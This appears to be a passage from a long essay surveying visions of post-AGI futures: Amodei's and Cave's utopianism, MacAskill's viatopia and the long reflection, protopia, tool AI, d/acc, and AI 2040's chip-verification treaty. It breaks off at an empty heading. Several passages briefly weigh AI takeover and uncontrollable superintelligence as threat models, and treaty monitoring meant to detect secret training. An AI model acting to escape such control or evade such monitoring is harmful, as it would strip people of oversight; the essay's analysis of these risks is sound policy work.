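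Amodei changed his mind about how fast to develop AI, but not about the future he wants it to bring. According to *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026), he sees pacing as a way to avoid catastrophe so that companies can go on to build AGI that ends disease and solves the climate crisis. The paper rejects the choice between apocalypse and utopia, arguing that claims of an imminent AGI apocalypse are spurious and that reckless spending on ever larger systems is the bigger threat.

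Amodei's record counts against the common worry that people who believe in a utopian vision will refuse to wait for it. If AI really can end most cancer within a decade, every month of delay means more deaths, and he has accepted some delay anyway. But he has accepted very little so far, and it is too early to know what he would do if a delay might make Anthropic lose its place among the leading AI companies.

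### Cave's pragmatic utopianism

The philosopher Stephen Cave, academic director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, has long studied the stories people tell about intelligent machines. In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, Cave (2026) argues that averting apocalypse is not enough and that people also need visions of utopia. If AGI is going to transform society, someone has to decide which transformations are wanted. Cave asks how AGI can help establish the conditions for human flourishing. This is a more modest aim than giving a complete account of the good life, since people who share the same conditions can still live very differently. He calls his position a pragmatic utopianism of humility and hope, and he draws on the turmoil of the twentieth century to reach it.

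That history is the main reason many people distrust the word "utopia". In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott studied projects such as Soviet collective farming and the forced resettlement of villagers in Tanzania. He found that the worst disasters combined four things: officials who reduced a complicated society to something they could count and manage, planners with great confidence that science could redesign it, a state willing to use force, and a population too weak to resist. The planners discarded practical knowledge they didn't know they needed, such as farmers' knowledge of their own soil. Isaiah Berlin argued that if a perfect and final society is possible, then no sacrifice is too great for it, and leaders will go on sacrificing other people's lives. Karl Popper thought utopian planning itself was at fault.

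Of the conditions on Scott's list, today's AI companies have the confidence and a powerful new way to count and manage people. But they can't force anyone to live in the future they want, and the public can still vote, sue and refuse. Superintelligence could change that by giving whoever controls it the power to force people and leaving the public unable to resist. Humility about AI would therefore require targets that people can revise and some protection for their power to refuse, as well as a modest tone.

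Hope also needs limits. McManus (2026), reviewing David Albertson and Jason Blakely's *Utopia for Our Century* in *Utopia and the socialist imagination*, describes the best utopian writing as hope without guarantees, between blind optimism and the resignation that passes for realism. Altman's essay does not meet that standard, because he tells readers that the takeoff has begun and the hardest part is over. Amodei comes closer, because he says several times that the good outcome is not assured and that in politics it will take a struggle.

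### What a target adds to a warning

A planner with a target can reason backwards from it, a method recognised in energy policy since the early 1980s, when John Robinson named it "backcasting". The planner starts from a future that people want, asks what would have to be true just before it, and repeats the question back to the present, whereas a forecaster projects present trends forward. Backcasting produces either a list of things to do now or a demonstration that the target is out of reach.

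To achieve Amodei's 95% cut in cancer deaths, hospitals would have to test new treatments on people, and regulators would have to approve them before patients could benefit. If AI produces far more candidate drugs, trials will run short of willing patients, trained staff, and regulators who can interpret the results. A country can take years to expand all of these, but it could begin before powerful AI exists. Nobody would identify these needs by studying how to prevent a takeover. The DeepMind Institute, which published Cave's essay, has also published one by Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas that evaluates eleven policies for the economic disruption AI may cause. Such policies are easier to evaluate once people have said how they want the gains shared.

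Backcasting works less well when people can't say what success would look like. Amodei says much less about what will give people's lives meaning when AI does most of the work than he does about disease, and people can't work backward from a goal that vague. Any mistake in the target also affects every step planned from it.

The second reason to have a target is that it motivates people. Amodei made this point when explaining why he wrote his essay, and Cave includes hope in the name of his position. Within the AI safety movement, however, hopeful visions have become scarcer. According to *Positive visions for AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's founders once aimed for an intelligence explosion and the colonisation of the universe. As AI came closer, the people most afraid of extinction turned to preventing it, those who worked on policy avoided talk that would make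 them look strange, and technical researchers became absorbed in the details of real systems. Each choice made sense for the person making it, but together they left the companies almost alone in describing the good outcome.

A motive can push people the wrong way, though. A reader who believes in the cures may want them sooner and conclude that safety work is in the way. Hans Jonas's rule from the last section addresses this danger by forbidding leaders to risk everything for a supreme good. A person can accept that rule and still want a target to help choose among the futures in which humanity survives.

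The third argument, from MacAskill and Assadi, is that a world can avoid disaster and still turn out badly. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill treats making the future better as a complement to preventing catastrophe, and compares the two with a simple model. The expected value of the future is S × F, where S is the probability that humanity survives and F is the value of the future if it does, as a fraction of the best achievable.

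Suppose the chance of survival, S, is 80% and the value of the surviving world, F, is 10% of the best possible, so the expected value is 0.08. Making survival certain would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making the surviving world as good as possible would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large.

MIRI would reject the 80% chance of survival. If the chance is only 10% and F is still 10%, the two gains are equal, at 0.09 each. If survival stays at 10% but F is 50%, the gain from survival is nine times the gain from a better future. Much of the disagreement is therefore about F, the quality of the future that people would get by default, and nobody has a good way to estimate it. Someone who thinks that free and prosperous people will solve most problems themselves should set F high and concentrate on survival, while someone who expects dictatorship or great unnoticed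 cruelty should set it low.

The model compares the size of two problems, but not how easy they are to solve. A treaty on AI chips is at least a definite goal, while "make the future ten times better" isn't one until somebody describes what better would mean. This is a fair criticism of the model, and also a reason to do what Cave asks.

### Who is writing the story

These arguments support having a target, but they don't support letting any particular person set it, and the best-known people proposing one stand to profit from the technology. In *Why Silicon Valley's Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You*, Liz Bucar (2026) treats their visions as eschatology, the religious studies term for beliefs about last things, and argues that such beliefs create duties in the present. Her examples in TIME are political. Zohran Mamdani thinks people build a good future out of things like free childcare,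 while Stephen Miller thinks America once had it and can recover it through deportations, and both are telling people what they are obliged to do today. Bucar argues that technology leaders' beliefs shape AI in the same way, behind closed doors.

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, made a harsher case in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in Noema in December 2025. He focuses mostly on the companies' warnings. He argues that an executive who says that AI might destroy humanity, and that his own company is careful enough to build it, makes himself indispensable. The warning justifies huge investment, makes ordinary regulation look petty and, as the present-harms camp also complains, distracts from harms already happening. A promise of utopia can have the same effects, because in either story the company that builds AI is the most important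 one in the world.

O'Sullivan's best evidence is what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The board, which had a duty to the company's mission of benefiting humanity, tried to dismiss Altman over doubts about his candour. Staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the main investor, offered to hire them all. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. O'Sullivan concludes that the talk of saving humanity gave way as soon as it conflicted with money. Some staff may simply have thought the board was wrong, but the episode shows that a written mission gave the board little power against the company's funder.

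Another of his arguments looks weaker now. He thought AGI was always predicted to be five to twenty years away, near enough to attract investment and far enough to postpone accountability. Since he wrote, the AI 2027 team has brought its forecasts forward to 2027, and it publishes scores that anyone can check.

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Héctor Pérez-Urbina (2025) tried to measure what the executives write. The "doctrine" is an excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. He identified 19 people with the most power over AI, including the heads of the leading companies and of venture capital firms that fund them. He found 32 texts of suitable length and kept 14, published between 2017 and 2025, two by each of the seven people who had written most on the subject. He then marked each sentence that expressed the doctrine, contradicted it, or responded to a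 concern about AI.

The marks produce two scores. "Adherence" is the weighted number of sentences for the doctrine per 1,000 words, minus the number against. "Balance" is the smaller of those two numbers divided by their sum, so it ranges from 0 for a one-sided text to 0.5 for an evenly divided one.

Ten of the 14 texts both promised a near-utopian future and presented technology as the main or inevitable cause of progress. Thirteen acknowledged risks but then managed them, justified them or played them down. The exception, Andreessen's manifesto, acknowledged none. Five of the seven authors moved closer to the doctrine between their two texts. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (2024) was among the most one-sided. Pérez-Urbina classed Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* as "benign techno-optimism" because it combines enormous hopes with non-technological remedies and denies that progress is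 automatic.

These counts show that the executives share a way of writing, but they are weaker evidence that the writing is misleading. The scheme counts rebutting a concern or proposing a technical fix as support for the doctrine, even if the rebuttal is correct or the fix would work. The thirteen texts that acknowledge a risk and then move on include Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy, which score as strongly opposed to the doctrine, so this pattern doesn't distinguish serious responses from token ones. Two texts per author are also weak evidence of a trend. Pérez-Urbina warns that the scores are rough guides and that his study can't show what effect the texts had on anyone.

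The best reply to the charge of self-interest is that having a stake in a forecast doesn't make it false. Whether Amodei's claims about cancer are right depends on biology, and critics can check his reasoning because he explained it. People who build AI also know things about it that outsiders don't. Amodei raised the objection himself in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he complained about company leaders who talk as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation, and said it was dangerous to see companies as shaping the world on their own.

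Amodei's actions are better evidence of his intentions than his writing. A call for everyone to slow down requires little of the person making it, and might help a leading company keep its position. Goertzel, who has worked on AGI for decades, suspects that Amodei's September appeal was meant to fail. Delaying his own company's next model is harder to explain as marketing, although a delay of two or three days is a small sacrifice.

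This reply rebuts the suspicion that the visions are lies, but it doesn't address who has the authority to choose. Even if Amodei were honest and right about every disease, that wouldn't give him the authority to decide which countries lead, how long people should live or what they will do all day. Those are choices about how to live, and expertise in biology doesn't settle them.

Cave's essay tests whether outside authors solve the problem. He is an academic who doesn't run an AI company, but his publisher, the DeepMind Institute, belongs to one. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company launched the institute in September 2026 with the message that AGI is close. Hassabis was one of the three people who signed the institute's introduction. These ties are no reason to dismiss Cave's argument, but they do mean that a company chose which utopian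 to publish, and readers should want to see others that it didn't choose.

For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020 about which stories about AI dominate and which are missing. The scholars thought the public heard mostly about threats and miracle cures, from technology companies, the media and science fiction. They saw too few stories about what people might want from AI in ordinary life, and suggested help with cooking and cleaning, care for the elderly, making music, finding friends and protecting wildlife. The study didn't ask the public. Such stories plausibly stay rare, as the scholars suggested, because they are less sensational and so attract less attention and advertising money. If that is right, inviting more people to imagine good futures won't be enough, and someone other than an AI company or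 an advertiser will have to pay for the work and get it heard.

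## Viatopia: aiming at a state that keeps good futures open

William MacAskill thinks people can choose a target for AI without knowing what the best future is. In his January 2026 essay for Forethought, he observes that companies are racing to build superintelligence while almost nobody has described what should come after it. He told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that he has "no clue" what a good society would look like if people shared the world with trillions of AI beings. He proposes aiming for viatopia, a word he translates as "by way of this place". It is an intermediate state from which society is likely to reach a future close to the best possible.

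### A good next stop

People often know where to go next without knowing where they will end up. MacAskill gives the examples of a teenager with no career plan who gets a good education, and of lost travellers who climb to higher ground to look around. To find the equivalent for a society, he adapts the philosopher John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", which are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, wealth and freedom of thought. MacAskill's "societal primary goods" are things that would benefit a society whatever future its members wanted.

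He suggests material abundance, scientific and technological ability, gains from trade, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, and a very low risk of catastrophe. A society could have all of these and still choose badly, so he adds conditions for choosing well. People would keep many different futures possible and be able and motivated to reflect on their values. They would arrange debates so that better arguments win over time, and design decision procedures that give people as much as possible of what they value. These arrangements would also be hard to overturn.

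MacAskill calls the list provisional. It is also less neutral than the comparison with Rawls suggests, because it rules out some futures that people want. People who believe scripture has already settled how everyone should live have little use for a society that keeps the question open. They could live by their beliefs in a viatopia, but they couldn't impose them on everyone else.

### Popper's case against blueprints

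MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which means working out the ideal society and steering towards it. He rejects utopianism mainly because of its record. Since Plato's *Republic*, writers have described perfect societies that look dystopian to later readers, and he expects our descendants to find today's utopias abhorrent too.

Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, argued in *Utopia and Violence*, a 1947 address in Brussels, that planning for an ideal society tends to end in force, even when the ideal is benevolent. He began with the reasoning behind such planning, which many people would accept. An action is rational only if it serves some end, so it seems that to act rationally in politics, people must first settle their ultimate ends and draw up a blueprint of the ideal state.

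Science can't determine which ends are best, so people with different ideals disagree much as followers of different religions do. A planner who can't win them all over has to crush the rest. The work also takes a long time, and people change their minds along the way. If the target moves, the steps already taken may lead away from it. The planner can keep the target fixed only by suppressing criticism and, as far as possible, the memory of rival ideals.

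Popper avoids the opening argument by denying that political action needs a distant historical end. It can aim to relieve present misery. He wanted governments to fight concrete evils directly, for example by guaranteeing a minimum income or building hospitals, and to leave happiness to private effort. He thought people could agree about such evils much more easily than about an ideal society, because they suffer from these evils themselves or meet others who do. He also refused to treat one generation's misery as a means to the happiness of later generations, however many people would benefit.

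According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper also thought that a government that changes one institution at a time can see what the change did and correct it. If it changes everything at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result. *The Open Society as an Enemy* (Alexander, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with Soviet planners, who judged success partly by how much raw material a factory used. By 1957, Nikita Khrushchev was complaining that chandeliers had become heavy enough to pull out of the ceiling.

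Viatopia avoids part of Popper's criticism. He defined utopians as people who insist on settling their ultimate goal first, and MacAskill declines to do that. People with different ideals could support the same intermediate state, so its supporters would have fewer rivals to crush. But it is still a target for a whole society, and reaching it may require people alive now to make sacrifices for distant generations. Somebody would also have to defend its "stable" arrangements against people who want to overturn them. Popper would have asked how society could remove bad rulers from that job, and the essay does not yet include an answer.

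### Protopia

MacAskill treats Popper's "piecemeal engineering" as an early version of protopianism, a name he takes from the technology writer Kevin Kelly. In *Protopia*, a 2011 post on his blog The Technium, Kelly described protopia as a state that is better today than it was yesterday, though perhaps only a little. In a later and fuller account, he puts the improvement at 1% or 2% a year. If such improvement could be measured, a society improving by 1% a year would be about twenty times better off after three centuries.

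Kelly expects new technologies to keep creating problems. Ships created shipwrecks and cheap food created obesity, and he thinks AI will create the greatest problems of all. But in his view, each round of problems and solutions gives people a few more choices about how to live. They steer by watching what a technology does in use, comparing its harms with those it replaced, and inventing remedies.

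MacAskill sees much to like in this but doesn't think it will be enough for superintelligence. Many huge problems will arrive at once, and people will need some way to rank them. Without one, they may take short-term gains at the expense of the long term.

The two men agree more than this contrast suggests. Kelly also wants people to increase their options at every turn. He warns that protopia works only if no catastrophe interrupts its compounding progress, and he wants institutions that guard against nuclear war and asteroids. They differ more about how much time there is. Kelly thinks people will need decades to understand the benefits and drawbacks of large language models, while AI 2027 forecasts that AI will probably be able to replace a company's entire research staff during 2027. If AI transforms society within a few years, people won't have decades of use to learn from.

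Small steps can also lead to the wrong place. Alexander pictures all possible societies as a landscape in which height represents how well a society is doing. A reformer who only steps uphill will stop at the top of the nearest hill, even if a much higher mountain lies across the valley. Alexander thinks Popper missed the possibility of changing a set of connected policies together without rebuilding the whole society. His examples are Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal and Clement Attlee's reforms in Britain after the Second World War.

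Crossing a valley means making some things worse for a while, and Popper distrusted that kind of sacrifice. Alexander answers that people must be willing to bear the sacrifices a reform requires, and he notes that the public enthusiastically supported both programmes. A slowdown in AI would need similar support, because people would give up some benefits now for a safer position later.

### Whether to hurry the cures

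Utopians, protopians and viatopians would approach MacAskill's question of whether to speed AI up or slow it down differently. Utopians whose ideal is a world without disease have a strong reason to hurry, while those whose ideal is a world where people do their own thinking might stop AI altogether. Utopianism offers no way to choose between these ideals, and no advice about what to do if the chosen one turns out to be a mistake.

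Protopians would look for the most urgent evil. Disease is an obvious candidate, since patients are dying now and can describe what they are going through. An AI takeover seems less urgent by Popper's standard because nobody has experienced one. But Popper didn't apply the standard that strictly. In the same address, he warned that the new weapons might destroy civilisation, and he supported an international police force to prevent war. A protopian can therefore take a future catastrophe seriously, but has no rule for weighing it against deaths happening today.

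A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of MacAskill's essay *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* asked for cases in which protopians and viatopians would act differently, since both seem to pursue the same goods. For a hypothetical case in which they would, suppose that 8 billion people are alive and that delaying AI by a year would lead to 10 million deaths that its cures would have prevented.

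If the delay lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it saves 80 million of those people on average, and even a protopian who counts only people now alive should accept it. The same protopian should refuse a delay that lowers the chance by only a tenth of a point, which saves 8 million on average. A viatopian would probably still accept, because extinction would also end every future people might have chosen. In this example, the two disagree about any reduction smaller than an eighth of a percentage point.

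A viatopian may struggle to decide when a delay should end. If any small reduction in risk justifies another year's delay, the delay could go on forever, and the patients' deaths would never be reason enough to end it. MacAskill lists both abundance and low risk, but he doesn't say how much weight to give each. Slowing down might also threaten the other conditions on his list, for example if a dictatorship took the lead. A viatopian knows which questions to ask about a proposed delay but needs forecasts to answer them.

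### The long reflection and the value of waiting

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord had earlier promoted a more specific idea, the long reflection. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe. Then, in a stable world, people would debate what makes a good life and work out what the most flourishing society would be before making any irreversible choices. MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one possible viatopia.

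The forum commenter suggested another, based on markets. Governments would prevent any one superintelligence from dominating, tax activities that harm others, and let the future emerge from people's choices. A second commenter replied that an efficient market can still leave billions of people in poverty. Economists call an outcome efficient if nobody can gain without somebody else losing, which may be true of a very unequal world. The first commenter agreed that the proposal would depend heavily on redistribution.

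The case for waiting rests on the value of better information. In an invented example, people can commit now to future A, which has a 60% chance of being the best future, worth 100, and is otherwise worth 20. Committing now is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68 on average.

If people wait and reflect, they have a 90% chance of choosing the best future, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92 on average. If there is also a 5% risk that they lose everything while they wait, waiting is worth 0.95 × 92 = 87.4, still much better than 68. Waiting stops being better once that risk exceeds 1 − 68/92, or about 26%.

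The result depends heavily on the numbers, as a few changes show.

| Version of the example | Commit now | Wait, with a 5% risk | Waiting stops paying above a risk of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68 | 87.4 | 26% |
| Reflection raises the chance of a right choice only to 70% | 68 | 72.2 | 11% |
| A wrong choice is worth 80 instead of 20 | 92 | 93.1 | 6% |
| Committing now also carries a 5% risk of losing everything | 64.6 | 87.4 | 30% |

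Waiting is most valuable when people can learn a lot and when a wrong choice would make the future much worse. Someone who thinks that most surviving societies would turn out nearly as good as the best has little reason to wait.

The example assumes that people can score whole futures on one scale, that losing everything scores zero, and that delay itself does no harm. The last assumption is false for anyone who dies before a cure arrives. The example also assumes that the people who wait will still be the ones who choose. If a faction might seize power during the wait and impose a future worth 20, and the 5% risk of losing everything remains, waiting becomes worse than committing once the chance of a takeover exceeds about 28%.

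Risk also accumulates over a long wait. If the chance of losing everything is 1% each year, the cumulative risk passes 26% after about 30 years. A thousand-year reflection would be worthwhile only if the annual risk stayed below about 0.03%. This is why supporters of the long reflection put safety first.

Even a safe society would keep changing while it waited. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that people may gradually hand more decisions to AI systems, and that a handful of companies currently determine how those systems use their discretion. One of his readers asked whether an aligned superintelligence could answer the hard questions better than people can. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that people can't leave every problem to such a system, because some challenges arise early and some windows of opportunity close early.

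### Five kinds of hopeful future

Viatopia competes with other proposals for the future. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, sorts hopeful proposals into five clusters, which can overlap or combine.

| Cluster | What would happen | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance aligns incentives | Great wealth and cheap bargaining make cooperation more attractive than conflict | Nobody gains decisive power first, and defence is easier than attack |
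| Liberal pluralism | Communities live by their own values, and anyone may leave | Some institution can protect the right to leave, even against a superintelligence |
| Waypoint futures, including viatopia and the long reflection | People keep their options open until they know more | What people learn is worth more than the delay costs |
| Cosmic bargains | Humanity accepts a limited share of the universe from its AI successors | The AIs have some reason to offer the deal and keep it |
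| Preference extrapolation, including coherent extrapolated volition | AI works out what people would want on reflection | The AI doesn't distort their wishes |

The essay distinguishes visions of a destination from visions of a process. A cosmic bargain is a destination because it fixes the structure of the future in one settlement. Liberal pluralism and viatopia are processes, whose supporters describe the conditions under which people should make choices but leave the results open. People who choose a destination will give up other options to reach it, which supporters of a process would count as a failure. A process therefore suits people who aren't sure what to aim for.

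Much of the disagreement between these camps comes from forecasts and from beliefs about ethics. People who mainly fear that terrorists will misuse AI tend to accept more concentrated power, while those who mainly fear lock-in prefer to spread power, even if that brings some disorder. People's choices also depend on whether they expect defence to be easier than attack, and whether they think a good enough reasoner could discover moral truths. Two people who agree about what makes life good could still support different visions because they expect different weapons to be developed.

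The most serious gap the essay finds in most of these visions is the transition. Their supporters describe a stable world but skip the dangerous years before it, when AI is advancing quickly, the institutions for cooperation are unfinished, and nobody has settled who will hold power. Rivals might rush to gain an advantage before abundance arrives. The slowdown ending of AI 2027 covers those years, but even in that ending a small group ends up in control. MacAskill's essay has the same gap, because it explains the concept of viatopia and leaves the details to later essays. AI 2040, a detailed plan, is one attempt to fill it.

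*Mapping Positive Visions* identifies one thing people could do now whichever vision they prefer, which is to speed up the development of tools for reasoning, forecasting, negotiating and checking agreements. Pluralists need these tools so that different communities can live together, and supporters of a long reflection need them to reflect well. This seems the most practical advice in the debate, although the same tools could help a faction outmanoeuvre everyone else.

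The research organisation RAND has also proposed that the United States keep its options open, in a paper described in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026). RAND calls this strategy "Freedom of Action". Because so much about the path to superintelligence is unknown, RAND wants the country to invest now in AI safety, ways to verify agreements, better-informed decision makers and emergency plans.

Many of these measures would fit on MacAskill's list, but the strategy aims both to secure American geopolitical advantage and to ensure that humanity survives with its agency intact. A stronger position for one country may leave others with fewer choices. The instruction to keep options open is therefore incomplete until somebody specifies whose options, and a viatopia for everyone would sometimes require a leading country to give up some of its own.

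### Safety before reflection

In the long reflection, people would first make the world safe and postpone irreversible decisions until they had thought them through. But as *Mapping Positive Visions* explains, making the world very safe probably requires large irreversible decisions about global government, the settlement of space, changes to the human mind and the use of AI. These are the same decisions that people were supposed to reflect on first. For example, an authority strong enough to stop anyone from building a dangerous superintelligence may also be too strong for anyone to abolish.

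One reply is that a safety regime could resemble a constitution, which people can amend if enough of them agree. The essay accepts this only in part, because a rule can be so hard to change that it is effectively locked in, and advanced AI could make it even harder to change.

A better reply is that irreversibility comes in degrees. A treaty that limits AI chips settles much less than a decision about which values to spread across the galaxy, even if the treaty proves hard to repeal. The objection is right that nobody can keep every future open, but people can still prefer the safety measure that closes off the fewest. Viatopia is then a useful standard for comparing plans, though this is less than MacAskill hoped for when he called it a "north star".

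### When reflection should end

No one has said who would declare a long reflection finished. In principle, people should stop when the expected gain from another year of thinking is smaller than the expected loss from waiting. In the invented example, raising the chance of a right choice from 90% to 91% would add 0.8 to the expected value of the future. If the risk of losing everything is 1% a year, the expected loss from waiting a year would be about 0.9, so it would be time to choose.

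Nobody can measure the chance that humanity is right about the good life, so whoever had the authority would decide when to stop deliberating. An interim government that is allowed to stay in office until deliberation is finished has an obvious reason to say that it is unfinished. A government that already favours one answer might instead end the debate as soon as that answer is ahead.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested that viatopia should never end. Society would be a viatopia "all the way down", always ready to revise its view of which future to aim at. This resembles the philosopher Robert Nozick's proposal for a utopia made up of many different communities. Ramsahoye (2026) warns in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* that such an arrangement could become "perpetual pluralism", in which cultures stay different forever and people never use reflection to choose between better and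 worse ones. Ramsahoye considers that a moral catastrophe, though a lesser one. Anyone who values variety for its own sake, or who doubts that moral progress has a single direction, will find it less worrying.

People wouldn't have to end the whole reflection at once, though. They could make choices that later generations can reverse, and require much wider agreement for the few that can't be reversed. A community could try a new way of life long before anyone decided what to do with other galaxies. This would reduce the power of whoever ends the debate. But somebody would still have to judge which choices are reversible, and people who wanted quick approval would argue that theirs were.

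### Whether people would wait

Readers of Forethought's newsletter also doubted that the public would support a pause for thought, or that AI companies and the people AI may replace would agree before anyone made an irreversible choice. One reader objected to MacAskill's frequent use of "we", writing that most people can't or won't have such a discussion, so expecting a useful consensus is itself utopian.

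MacAskill can reply that viatopia requires less agreement than a utopia does. People can want less war and a lower risk of catastrophe without sharing an ideal, and Popper was probably right that they agree about evils more easily than about ideals. They would also have to postpone only the irreversible choices. Viatopia includes abundance, and doctors could use many new treatments without settling humanity's long-term future.

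This makes viatopia easier to accept, but it doesn't give MacAskill or anyone else the authority to choose it. *Mapping Positive Visions* acknowledges that the proposals it surveys come almost entirely from AI safety, effective altruism and closely related circles. MacAskill helped found effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. A small group of people with similar training has drawn up the list of what every society supposedly needs, and people outside that group may want to add or remove items.

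The argument for waiting is also least persuasive to the people most likely to act alone. In the invented example, waiting is worth 87.4, so anyone more than about 84% sure that A is the best future will prefer to commit to it now. People who are dying may also prefer to hurry, for better reasons. Viatopia appeals most to people who doubt their own view of which future is best, and a ruler or company without that doubt would have to be stopped or persuaded in some other way.

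## Limited AI and delayed superintelligence: three proposals and one detailed plan

MacAskill's viatopia is a list of conditions, without a plan for reaching them. Other people have started instead with what kind of AI to build over the next ten or fifteen years, how fast to build it, and who should control it. They leave most of what comes afterwards open.

### Tools, defences and a normal technology

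In 2025 the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, published two scenarios to widen a debate it thought had narrowed to AGI, short timelines and central control. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote them using interviews and comments from 26 people.

One scenario describes a future with tool AI. Developers keep making AI more capable, but they build it to help people with defined tasks and limit its freedom to act on its own. People get many of the benefits they hope for from AGI without creating something that might take over. The scenario's weak point is its assumption that people will settle for tools. An agent that finishes a job is worth more to a customer than a tool that waits for the next instruction, and a programmer can turn a good tool into an agent by letting it act on its own answers. A reader who commented on the launch had polled the Effective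 Altruism Forum, and only one of 39 respondents wanted to ban agents. Nearly every expert whom Petrini and Erkers interviewed preferred tool AI for the near term, but a team member explained that most saw it as a way to postpone AGI until society was better prepared.

The other scenario is about d/acc, short for decentralised, democratic, defensive acceleration. The idea comes from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. It calls for speeding up technologies that protect people and favouring those that no central authority has to run. In the scenario, communities own microgrids that keep working when the main grid fails, and local farms and seed co-operatives back up large-scale agriculture. Buterin also wants secure open hardware and better defences against pandemics. The proposal's great strength is that these things are worth having whether or not superintelligence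 arrives. But it assumes that defence can keep up with attack at a price ordinary communities can pay. Petrini and Erkers themselves foresee a divide between places that can afford several days of backup power and places that can't. The blogger Zvi writes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that defensive technology won't be enough against a superintelligence, and that Buterin realises this.

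The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that people face a choice between doom and paradise. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they class AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly while people stayed in charge. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the spread of those products through the economy. The spread is slow because organisations have to rearrange their work around a new technology. Factory owners, for example, needed decades to get much out of electric motors because they first had to redesign the factory floor. This delay gives people time to learn from accidents and move into jobs supervising AI. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to make society resilient, and they oppose restricting advanced AI to a few trusted developers because that would concentrate power.

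Narayanan and Kapoor's weakest assumption is that the same delays will hold back AI research. An AI company doesn't need permission from a hospital or regulator to use a new model to design the next one. The AI Futures Project's November estimate of how much AI already speeds up AI progress suggests that companies are already doing this. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that an ability gives nobody much power until somebody deploys it. That is a good answer for medicine, but a weaker one for a system that a company uses internally and can't fully control.

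In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, the writer and technologist Ramez Naam (2026) contrasts a "Singleton" world, in which the most trustworthy people build one supremely powerful AI and everyone relies on its design, with a "Plural" world, in which many AIs compete and nearly everybody has access to powerful ones. He prefers the plural world, though he expects accidents and misuse in it, because the concentration of power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, whereas the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. A reader replied that diversity isn't automatically good, giving the example of a world with many kinds of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

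Naam leaves out a third option, in which many companies compete but none may build AI above an agreed level of ability. The group behind AI 2027 has proposed this.

### A recommendation in the form of a story

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published on July 9, 2026, tells a story in which humanity's decisions delay superintelligence from around 2030 to 2040. The recommended course is called Plan A. In their announcement, also titled *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call it "the least bad plan we currently know of". Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) reports that the main text is 90 pages long and that Thomas Larsen, who previously founded an AI safety advocacy group, started the project and had the final say.

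The team recommends that governments adopt Plan A but does not expect them to. The rest of the story is a forecast of what would happen if they did. Scott Alexander, who wrote some passages, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America makes only good decisions because the story requires it, while every other country behaves as it really would, including by trying to thwart America. The scenario is therefore open to the objection that China would refuse the deal or that the forecast effects wouldn't follow, but not to the objection that the US government would never be so wise.

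Readers have trouble keeping the two parts separate. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts, complained that he couldn't always tell which events the team was aiming for and which it had included for realism. Larsen referred him to a supplement that sorts the events into these two groups, but few readers of a story will check it.

### The deal of 2029

In the story, AI is the biggest issue in the 2028 US election. The next year, the president proposes to China that the two countries stop racing, and China accepts. It is worried about job losses, unrest and an AI that nobody controls, and it fears what America might do if it reached superintelligence first. Alexander adds that China is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

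Neither government trusts the other, so the plan relies on the fact that AI needs large numbers of specialised chips. A few factories make them, and most end up in data centres that use too much electricity to hide. In the first year, as Hamamoto describes it, the two countries do the following:

- Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them. An H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and the team uses it as its unit of computing power.
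- Within a year, the search extends to every company with more than 0.001% of the world's total, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents.
- Inspectors from each country visit the other's data centres.
- All new training stops. Companies can go on running existing models, while technicians fit devices that would reveal any secret training.

About 1% of the chips sold can't be traced, mostly because of smugglers. Satellite images help to find half of those chips, and the governments offer cash and an amnesty for the rest. If 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001% of the total, the total is about 280 million, and the missing 0.5% is 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

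Alexander more cautiously assumes that 1.5% of chips might stay hidden, and reports the team's calculation that a secret project would need more than a decade to turn them into a decisive advantage. In *Plan A*, a list of open problems published the day after the scenario, Larsen (2026) admits that team members had different intuitions about such projects. Their best guess is that an intelligence explosion (runaway progress as AI builds better AI) goes six times slower with a tenth of the computing power, but the factor could be from 3.5 to 8.

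Outside work gives the general approach some support. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds workable ways to verify some international agreements on AI, but expects verification to be much harder for mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. Plan A focuses on data centres, which can't move. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo estimated that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, which is small compared with the cost of the data centres.

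### Open research and hostage computers

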